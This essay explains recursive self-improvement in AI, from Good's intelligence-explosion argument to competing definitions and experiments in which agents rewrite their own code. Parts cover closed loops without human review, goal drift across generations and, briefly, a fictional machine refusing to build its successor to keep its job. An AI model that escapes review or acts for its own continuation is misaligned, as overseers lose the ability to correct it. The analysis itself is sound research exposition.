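# Recursive self-improvement in AI, compared with recursion in knowledge, material production and institutions

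## Improvement loops and the idea of an intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system's improvements raise its capacity to make further improvements. Most people use the term to refer to artificial intelligence. AI systems now write much of the code, run many of the experiments and grade many of the test answers used to build new AI systems. Some researchers expect this to lead to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI-driven AI research makes capabilities grow ever faster, far past human level. Others expect progress to speed up until it reaches a limit, perhaps a shortage of chips or a kind of work that AI does badly.

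Usage of the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) varies. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ties RSI to full automation with no human needed (November 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies the term even where people still do almost all of the work.

### Good's argument

The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. From there the argument is short:

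1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than any person at designing machines.
3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than people should be able to design a better one.
4. That better machine would be a better designer still, and the step repeats.

Good only implied the repetition, which Ord describes as a chain in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

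The first two steps are nearly true by definition. The third is plausible, though it could fail if the first machine were already near the best that anyone can build, or if its abilities came mostly from a very large computer rather than clever design. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the one before, or how long the next one takes to build.

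Good came closest to quantifying the argument when answering an objection. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Good gave no calculation for the factor of two, though the argument depends on the price of the next improvement. Good also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and answered that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment.

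Good's predictions had mixed success. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. He also predicted a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement. That is a fair description of today's systems, although they don't use the tiny radio transmitters he thought might connect the artificial neurons. Until an ultraintelligent machine was built, Good expected people and machines working closely together to perform the best intellectual feats.

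AI research is now in that in-between stage, which the argument does not cover. Good's machine is better than people at every intellectual activity, while current systems are better at some and do poorly at others, so step 2 does not follow for them as it stands. The important question is which parts of designing an AI system they do well, and answering it requires knowing what that work consists of.

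### How a current AI model is made

A language model is a neural network, which in practice is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set up a training process to find these numbers instead of writing them by hand.

The first stage is pretraining. A training program feeds the network an enormous collection of text, piece by piece, and the network predicts each next piece. The program measures how far off the predictions were, which is called the training loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers already use language models on a massive scale to judge which data to keep, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which presents the findings of a workshop at Georgetown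 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

A pretrained model continues text well but is unreliable at following instructions or finishing a long task, so developers train it further. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each task needs an environment, a simulated workplace with files, tools and a standard of success. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, by the pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion (2026), gives the example of a cross-border company buyout, for which a data company would hire an expert to assemble the documents, spreadsheets and grading criteria. AI systems can do much of this work too. The grader is often a language model, and at a July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues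 describe, an employee of a leading AI company reported using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments.

Neither stage has a fixed recipe. Researchers test ideas about how to arrange the network, which data to mix or how to score an attempt on small models, where a failure wastes little computing power, before trying them in a large run. Somebody has to propose the experiment, write the code, fix crashes, interpret the result and decide which ideas should get more chips. AI systems are strongest at the middle steps. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

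AI's ability to come up with research ideas is harder to judge. In one Anthropic project of April 2026, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes a harder test. Owen and Bye asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

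Developers next evaluate the model. They run it on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, and test it for dangerous abilities and bad conduct. Models can do much of the grading, but in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

All of this depends on code and chips. The code spreads a training run across a data centre, restarts it after a fault and records what happened. Writing code is the part of the work that AI has taken over most. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. AI systems can also help to design chips and write software that uses them better, but factories still have to make the chips and a grid has to supply the electricity. Anthropic says that the supply of chips and electricity could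 hold back progress even if the models themselves kept getting more capable.

Toner and colleagues rank these tasks from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and then coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. In late 2026, AI systems at the leading companies do much of the engineering and experimental work, some of the work of coming up with ideas, and little of the strategy and leadership. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Such a system is far more capable than autocomplete but still well short of the machine Good described.

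### Feedback, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

In a feedback loop, the output of a process later becomes an input to the same process. Ord gives the example of a microphone near a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a sound, the speaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. In the AI loop, AI systems do research and engineering that produces better models, which then do the same work. Each cycle can take months or years.

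To compare one pass through an improvement loop with the next, researchers need a unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs to progress: computation (or "compute"), algorithms and data. Algorithmic efficiency measures the contribution of better methods by how little training computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It doubles when the same capability takes half the computation. Effective compute is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

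Suppose that last year a company needed 100 units of computation to train a model to a certain test score, and that this year's methods need only 25. Algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Suppose the company also has twice as many chips and spends 200 units on its new model. Its effective compute, meaning the computation it would have needed to train an equally good model with last year's methods, has risen from 100 units to 200 × 4 = 800. The chips account for a factor of two and the methods for a factor of four. AI systems doing research can raise the second factor without anybody buying more hardware.

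Real rates are similar or higher. Training computation for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. These measurements are rough, but multiplied together they imply that effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year.

One difficulty is that algorithmic progress can be measured in more than one way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates the fall in computation needed for a fixed capability, which is the sense used here, from the rise in capability with a fixed amount of computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a more awkward problem. It presents evidence that the efficiency gain depends heavily on the scale of computation at which it is measured. The fourfold gain in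 the example might be twofold for a small model and tenfold for a huge one. If so, some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is a by-product of ever larger training runs, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make smaller gains than the yearly figures indicate.

### Four loops

Loops of this kind existed long before computers. A new mathematical method makes other discoveries easier, including discoveries of further methods. A lathe can cut the parts for a more accurate lathe. A parliament can vote to change its own voting rules. These are examples of knowledge, material and institutional recursion, respectively, and they are useful comparisons for the AI loop because people have observed them for a long time.

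Improvement loops differ in what they improve, their acceptance criterion and their resource limit. The acceptance criterion is the test a proposed change must pass before anyone keeps it and builds on it. The resource limit is the input whose scarcity sets how fast or how far the loop can run.

| Loop | What is improved | What decides whether a change is kept | What runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
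| AI loop | AI models, and the code and methods for training them | Test scores, automated graders, the judgement of researchers | Chips, electricity, human attention |
| Knowledge recursion | Theories, methods, instruments | Proof, experiment, criticism by other researchers | Researchers, and discoveries that are still easy to make |
| Material recursion | Machines and factories | Whether the product works to specification and repays its cost | Raw materials, energy, parts from outside |
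| Institutional recursion | Rules and practices for making changes | Votes, courts, the approval of whoever holds authority | Agreement and time |

This division is a way of sorting cases, and researchers in each field use other names. Economists study the growth of knowledge as endogenous growth, engineers write about self-replicating machines, and constitutional lawyers write about amendment rules. The rows also overlap. An AI company draws on published research, depends on chip factories and sometimes rewrites its own rules for releasing a model, so one year of its work can belong to all four rows.

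### Whether a loop exists, and whether it accelerates

Any of these loops exists if its product goes back into the process and the improved version does the next round of work better. Whether the loop accelerates is a separate question, which requires comparing successive rounds to see whether the gains are growing or the rounds are getting shorter.

A company might take 12 months to build an AI model and, with that model's help, 10 months to build the next, with each model improving on the last by the same amount. If each later model takes five sixths as long as the one before, the times fall to 8.3 months, then 6.9, then 5.8, and progress keeps accelerating. If each saving is instead half the previous one, the times fall to 9 months, then 8.5, then 8.25, but never below 8, and progress levels off at 1.5 times the original pace. AI helps to build AI in both cases, and the first two development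 times are the same, so those times alone can't be used to tell which course progress will take.

When Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, he was asserting both that machines would take over the work of designing better machines and that their improvements would compound. The experts whose views Toner and colleagues report mostly agreed that companies will hand more of their research to AI, but disagreed about what happens then. One group expected the improvements to compound until AI far exceeds people, while the other expected slower progress and an early plateau. Each group could explain why evidence against its view would prove temporary.

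## What makes a loop recursive, and what the "self" is

Whether RSI has begun depends a great deal on what the term means. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that researchers often use it inconsistently. Four meanings are common, and an AI company can fit one but not another.

### Four definitions

On the loosest definition, a technology is recursively self-improving if it contributes to its own improvement. The blogger invertedpassion has something like this in mind when arguing that a crude form of RSI is already under way, with AI agents improving every part of the reinforcement learning process. Cunningham and colleagues object that the definition could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, including hammers, which smiths use to make better hammers.

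A compiler that compiles itself is a good example from computing. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they can use the old version to build the new one. Say they find a way to make translated programs run 10% faster. They add it to the compiler's code and translate that code with the old compiler. The new compiler produces faster programs but runs at the old speed, because the old compiler translated it. When they use the new compiler to translate its own code again, the resulting compiler also runs 10% faster. A third pass produces exactly the same program as the second, so the compiler improves itself once and then gets no better until a person has another idea.

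A stricter definition requires each improvement to raise the capacity to make more improvements. It goes back to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term RSI and may have coined it. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* quotes his description of a "seed AI" as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky expected that a seed AI would need some intelligence before it could benefit from working on itself.

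Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a scale that Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015 to distinguish recursive self-improvement from simpler kinds of self-change. Programs at the bottom level change themselves without getting better, such as computer viruses that rewrite their own code. Programs at the next level, such as those that search for good neural network designs, get better at a task by a fixed method, with diminishing returns. The method of improvement itself improves only at the top level. Wen's survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), likewise warns that repeated optimisation alone is not recursive improvement.

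Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives a precise test. A round of improvement shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions:

1. The old system helped to make the new one, so that changing some part of the old system would have changed how the new one came about.
2. The new system needs less work than the old one did for a further improvement of comparable size, or gets a bigger improvement out of the same resources.

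Sunehag counts a process as RSI only if this happens generation after generation, with the same rules for scoring improvements and counting work throughout.

The word "comparable" matters because the test measures each improvement against the system that produced it. Suppose a program takes 10 hours to raise its score on a benchmark from 50 to 60, and its successor takes 12 hours to get from 60 to 70. Even if the successor could get from 50 to 60 in one hour, it shows no recursive gain if ten points is the improvement that counts, because its own next ten points took more work than its predecessor's did.

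A system can pass the test without being at all intelligent. One of Sunehag's examples is a program that looks up strings of 0s and 1s in an unsorted catalogue. It splits the catalogue into two piles by the first digit, splits the matching pile by the second digit, and so on, setting aside the piles that do not match. Later searches can start from those piles, so for a suitable series of requests each round takes less work than the one before. If someone undoes the first split of a round, the next round loses its saving.

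Others use RSI to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Favaro and Clark define it this way in Anthropic's account, and the AI Security Institute's definition is similar. Clark had written in October 2025, according to Scientific American, that the field had not reached self-improving AI but had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

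Anthropic's definition is about what a system can do, so a company could have such a system and still keep people in charge of research. Even automating every task might not automate the whole job. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI will be able to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential.

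Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps making AI progress faster without growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. This defines the loop by the pace of progress and doesn't specify who does the work.

Many published definitions mix several criteria. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers, combines full automation with a rising capacity to improve. In its definition, an AI system designs a more powerful version of itself, which is better at AI development and can therefore design an even more powerful one.

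The mixture matters most to people who want to regulate RSI, because they need to separate it from ordinary AI development. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell the two apart and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. Jackson works on the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, which defines RSI as an AI system making itself meaningfully more capable by improving its architecture, training process or code, and then using the improved version to make further improvements. Under this definition, an AI system that speeds up training code is doing routine development until the resulting model helps develop the next one.

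AI companies already use their new models this way, so the line is not much help without a threshold for how much of the improvement has to come from the AI. The Institute for Security and Technology expects RSI to build up gradually and says there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

### Automation and acceleration

Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that AI does all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips. Each model does research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, but each improvement takes twice as much research as the last because the easy ideas have been used up. If the first improvement takes 12 months, the second takes 16 and the third more than 21. Progress slows down even though the AI is improving itself without human help.

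Cunningham and colleagues make this criticism of Good, who inferred an intelligence explosion directly from the premise that machines could design better machines. Diminishing returns of this kind are common. They report that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

Sunehag's test excludes the example because each model needs more work than its predecessor to make its own next improvement. But research uses more than one kind of work, so a company can have recursive gains and still not speed up. One model might take 1,000 hours of researchers' time and a million hours of chip time to produce its successor, while the successor takes 500 hours of researchers' time and two million hours of chip time to produce the next. The company has a recursive gain if it counts researchers' hours. If its chips supply a million hours a month,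 however, the chip work takes one month in the first round and two in the second. Sunehag counts human and machine work separately, and a round takes at least as long as the slower of the two.

Recursive gains can also run out. If an improvement of a certain size takes 100 steps, and each new system needs at least one step fewer to make the next improvement of that size, the number of steps can drop at most 99 times before it reaches one. A longer run of gains would need the improvements to get bigger, or some other change in what the system starts with.

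Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require full automation, because the definition holds the amount of human work constant but allows it to be large. For example, a company might have 100 researchers who choose every project, and keep both its staff and its chips constant. If each new model doubles the amount of research they get done, while each improvement takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, a first round of 12 months would be followed by one of 9 months and one of less than 7. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, people similarly continue to set the direction of research and judge the results while the gains in efficiency compound.

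Faster progress alone does not establish any of this, because progress can also speed up when more people, chips and data go into it. Sunehag gives the example of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It recorded 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. AI developers train models on selected public code, so later models benefit from work done all over the world. Models could then improve faster even if each improvement took more total work than the last.

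### Where the system ends

Every definition that mentions a "self" or a "system" assumes a boundary around it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a page copied by a photocopier. The page hasn't copied itself, but the process looks more like self-copying if the boundary also includes the copier and its power supply. Sunehag insists on keeping the boundary fixed throughout a comparison, because moving it can make outside help count as the system's own work.

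The narrowest candidate for the self is one set of parameters, which AI researchers usually call weights. Weights do nothing until a program runs them, and using a model does not normally change its weights. To modify itself completely, a bare model would need access to an adequate description of its own weights and of the machinery that runs them. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that current models have this access.

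A model with its tools is a more natural "self" than the model alone. The program around the model writes prompts, runs tests and keeps notes, and an agent can sometimes improve this program without changing the model's weights. A prompt from the program counts as outside help if the self is only the model, but as part of the system's own work if the self includes the program.

The self could also be a line of successive models, in which one model helps write the code and prepare the data for the next. The two may share no weights, but code, data and methods carry over, including some that the older model produced.

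A still wider boundary includes the whole company. The researchers' ideas are then part of the system, so a company that builds a better model with its own staff has already improved itself without outside help, and full automation is no longer a useful test. People who talk about full automation therefore put the researchers outside the boundary.

Finally, the self could be the whole research field. The essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* takes this view, with automatic differentiation as its example. Researchers used to work out by hand, for each family of models, the formulas for how each parameter affects the training loss. Software such as Theano automated this work and opened the field to many more people, so AI research became better at improving AI without any program rewriting itself.

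The boundary also affects what counts as an outside input. In Cunningham and colleagues' simplest model, the supply of chips is fixed. In a broader one, better AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips. Extra chips would be an outside input in the first model but part of the loop in the second, so whether the same history meets the definition of self-sustaining acceleration could depend on the boundary chosen.

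### Is there a self at all?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. AI agents that work together are usually copies of the same trained model, and Salvaggio expects copies left alone to converge on the same tasks. In Salvaggio's version of Ord's microphone and loudspeaker analogy, the echoes turn into noise because nothing new enters the loop.

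Salvaggio cites a summer 2026 experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents could do the engineering, but they persisted with approaches that had become obviously fruitless. Something has to set the standard of success and change it when it stops being useful, and Salvaggio argues that current models can't do this equally well for every part of themselves. Taken to its conclusion, the objection is that the loop consists only of models, tests and the people who keep changing both, with no self.

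One reply is that a loop needs a lineage of systems, but no single program has to persist. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes RSI as one AI system creating a better one, which then creates a better one still. Sunehag's test also compares a producer with its successor and doesn't require them to be the same program. Similarly, a family can get better at a trade over generations, even though its individual members die.

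I find no way around half of the objection, though.

Treating the lineage as the "self" resolves the question of identity, but it does not provide the direction that Salvaggio finds missing. A lineage can show recursive gain even if people have to choose the problems and tests for every generation, but the process is then not fully automated. The agents' failures in the experiment are therefore evidence against full automation, but not against recursive self-improvement under the looser definitions.

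Whether the same system persists also matters for safety. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen reserves "true" RSI for an AI that understands and directly modifies itself. Such an AI would probably understand how its preferences work and might be able to preserve them through each change. An AI that trains a separate successor faces much the same problem people face now in giving a new system the intended goals, and the goals could drift a little with each generation.

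### Five cases

The compiler is the easiest case to classify, and an AI proof of a famous theorem is one of the most misleading. In September 2026, as Sunehag recounts, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof did not make the agents better at building AI. The next day, other researchers used a language model to build on the proof and established a further result, which is knowledge recursion. The original proof would enter the AI loop if developers trained a later model on it or if its methods helped with AI research.

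Whether using AI to lay out chips counts as recursive self-improvement depends more on what the "self" includes. An AI system that arranges the components of a chip helps to improve AI if developers train later models on that chip. But the layout system and the later models may be quite different, in which case the loop is recursive only if the "self" is a company or the whole field.

| Case | Contributes to its own improvement | Recursive gain | AI does the whole job | Self-sustaining acceleration |
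|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | Yes | Slight: programmers wait less for the next version | No, people write the new version | No |
| A model that writes most of a company's code | Yes, if the code helps to build the next model | Likely in researchers' hours, unclear in total work | No, people choose goals and judge results | Not from this alone |
| An agent that rewrites its own program | Yes | Sometimes, in limited experiments | For the program, perhaps; not for the model inside it | Not so far, as gains tend to level off |
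| AI-designed chip layouts | Yes, with a wide enough boundary | Only if the new chips lead to better layout programs | No, people and factories do the rest | No |
| An AI proof of a famous theorem | Not unless it feeds into AI development | No | No | No |

### The answers for AI in late 2026

AI clearly contributes to its own improvement, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it has had feedback loops for a long time.

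The evidence for recursive gain is mixed. Wen finds that, in limited settings, some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that nobody has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached Yampolskiy's top level. Inside AI companies, agents can reduce the hours researchers spend on each improvement while using more computation, so whether there is a gain may depend on which of the two a company counts.

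AI does not yet do the whole job of building its successor. Anthropic says so and adds that AI reaching that point is not inevitable. The company's chart of AI's share of its work, published in 2026, shows 0% at the highest level of automation. Narayanan takes even that level to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, which would still fall short of building a successor.

Self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun either. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would occur only if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain per point since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9%. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the second has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

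## Experiments in which AI systems modify AI systems

AI companies rarely publish enough about their own research to settle whether their systems show recursive gain. Small experiments can settle more, because researchers can hold one part of a loop fixed while another changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to July 2026, almost three quarters of which appeared in 2026.

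The survey sorts the papers by what the AI system improves, and then by how much people are involved. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, a person reviews each change, as a programmer does with code that an assistant suggests. A "human-on-the-loop" system tests its changes automatically, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a "closed loop", the system makes, tests and applies changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe human-on-the-loop systems. A program can run unattended for a week and still count as one if people check the outcome before anyone uses it. Closed loops are rare, whatever the system improves, and Chen, Wang and Qu worry most about a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" with nobody checking.

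### What the systems change

The least ambitious systems revise only their answers. *AREX* (2026) describes an agent for difficult research questions that drafts an answer and estimates its confidence. If its confidence is too low, it investigates further or starts again. The paper calls this recursive self-improvement, but the model is unchanged when it starts the next question. The gains also take a lot of computation. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a comparison of 34 ways of using extra computation on an answer, in which the best gain was 7.1 points, with about 20 times the usual amount.

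A model can also change its weights by producing its own training data. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets maths problems and another solves them. The problem-setter earns the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, which keeps the problems hard but solvable. According to the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a small model gained 6.49 points on maths benchmarks this way. After a few rounds, however, the answers it had generated to train on got worse and its performance slipped. The loop changed the training data but not the training algorithm, which people had written.

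SEAL, a system from MIT, lets a model write its own study plan, including practice examples and training settings. A second training process rewards the model for plans that work. After this training, the model's study material taught it new facts better than material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, which means it had become better at improving itself. But SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode (Zhang and Li, 2026, *Recursive Self-Editing*), so the model that has just learned something does not write the next plan.

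In many of the best-known experiments, an AI system changes the program around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The harness is ordinary code, which current models write well, and testing a new version doesn't require training a new model.

Other systems change the scorer. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent gives coding agents feedback before the full test and evolves along with them. The most ambitious systems take over part of the research process, such as choosing training data, launching runs and deciding which results to pursue.

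Changing a deeper part of an AI system does not make a loop more recursive, because a program could redesign another model's whole training process and be no better at redesigning the next one. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* that the part of these systems that makes the improvements is "almost always a fixed program".

### One full cycle

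The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of a complete loop. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It also keeps an archive of many versions, much as many lineages continue at once in evolution.

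The archive began with one simple coding agent. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed, and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each of 80 iterations then went as follows:

1. **Choose a parent.** A fixed program picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
2. **Propose.** The parent studies the records of its own test attempts and describes a feature that might help.
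3. **Build.** The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test.** The child tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
5. **Keep.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.
6. **Start again.** The fixed program picks another parent, which may be the new child.

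One useful change was to the editing tool, which at first could only view or replace whole files and later could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. The idea alone was not enough, since of two agents that tried to add finer editing, one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5% (Li, Li and Li, 2026, *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*). Keeping weak agents also helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

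The Darwin Gödel Machine's run took about two weeks. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. In a 2026 comparison reported in 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), the starting agent already scored 60.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's method reached 86.7%.

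The more lasting result comes from versions of the experiment with one part removed. Li and colleagues collect the scores, using a 50-task sample of Polyglot:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, so each change builds on the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

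When the starting agent had to make every change, SWE-bench performance stopped at 39%, so 11 of the 30 points gained by the full system depended on letting improved agents make changes. In the full system, 51.3% of the modified agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change.

This is evidence of a better improver, but it has two weaknesses. First, both versions ran for 80 iterations, which may not use the same amount of computation. Some later agents made several attempts at a task and asked a model to choose the best, which takes more computation than one attempt. Second, the experiment used coding tests to improve a program that edits code, so the tests measured almost the same skill the program needs to improve itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this overlap a key assumption.

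*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers found that even in coding, an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement. Their system therefore judges a potential parent by how well all its descendants perform, so it can rank a mediocre agent with excellent descendants above a high scorer whose descendants perform poorly.

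### The old improver against the new one

A more direct experiment would compare the improvers themselves. Researchers would give the original system and its improved descendant the same agent to improve, one that neither has worked on, and a task that neither has practised. Both improvers would get the same underlying model and the same budget. Hidden tests would measure how much each improver raised the agent's performance, and the researchers would repeat the comparison enough times to rule out luck.

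Suppose the target system initially scores 40%. If the original improver raises that score to 50% and the descendant raises it to 56%, the descendant is better at making improvements. If both raise it to 50%, a higher benchmark score for the descendant itself shows only that it has become better at its own task.

To compare how well a system and its descendant make improvements, researchers need a fresh target and equal budgets. A system that has already improved itself has usually used up the easiest changes, so comparing its latest gain with its first would make a better improver look worse. On a familiar target, the descendant might also simply reuse a change that worked before. Equal budgets matter because almost any search finds more if it runs longer. If one improver has notes from earlier attempts, the researchers also have to decide whether those notes are part of the improver or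 outside help.

Passing this test would not prove that progress accelerates, because the descendant may face a harder job when it next tries to improve itself.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, ran an experiment close to this design. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the procedure that turned an agent's failures into instructions for the next change, and no agent could alter it. A hyperagent is one program containing both the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements, and it can edit both. The researchers let hyperagents evolve for 100 iterations on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on designing rewards for training simulated robots. Across five runs, the median score for predicting acceptance rose from zero to 0.71. When the researchers kept the original version of the part that makes improvements fixed, the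 median stayed at zero.

The researchers then moved the evolved improvers to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems, and stopped them from changing any further. Each had 50 iterations to produce a better grader. The original improver had a median gain of zero. Improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the earlier tasks also gained roughly nothing, while the evolved hyperagents made large gains. The hyperagents had acquired methods that are useful for almost any task, such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking which changes had worked.

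Of these results, this one is the strongest evidence that an AI system can become a better improver, but the baseline was weak. The original improver was deliberately simple, and the initial grader scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. The evolved hyperagents also brought their own task-solving code, so the comparison was not quite even. A further comparison indicated that nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. The underlying model stayed frozen throughout, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the improvement accelerates.

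### Eight days of unattended rewriting

Weco AI, a company that makes research agents, tried the same kind of comparison with a much stronger starting point. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a measurable goal, such as making a machine-learning model more accurate, and rewrites the program until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the new research agent gets a higher average score on hidden data than any earlier one.

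The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. It began with a pared-down research agent, and the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which each became the best version so far. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs also made progress but kept only two and four rewrites, so the main run's seven may have been due to luck.

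The gains carried over to new problems. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any of the tasks used for selection. On that task, an intermediate version and the final version found the same family of improvements in every run, while the human-built agent found a comparable solution in at most one run.

Much of the improvement came from using the same budget better. The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring draft and included its full history in the prompts for drafting and improving solutions. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution so far. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history. This made typical prompts seven to about fifty times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and allowed more attempts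 where money was the limit.

However, Weco's human-built outer agent made all seven rewrites. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents it rewrote ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each improved agent became the next one to be edited, but none did any editing. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The gaps between them showed no sign of shrinking, and there was little reason for them to shrink because the editor stayed the same.

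Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first half of the run take over the outer loop, while in a parallel set of runs the human-built agent continued to run it. Both agents started with the same research agent to improve, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The evolved agent's runs ended at an average of 0.780 and the human-built agent's at 0.782.

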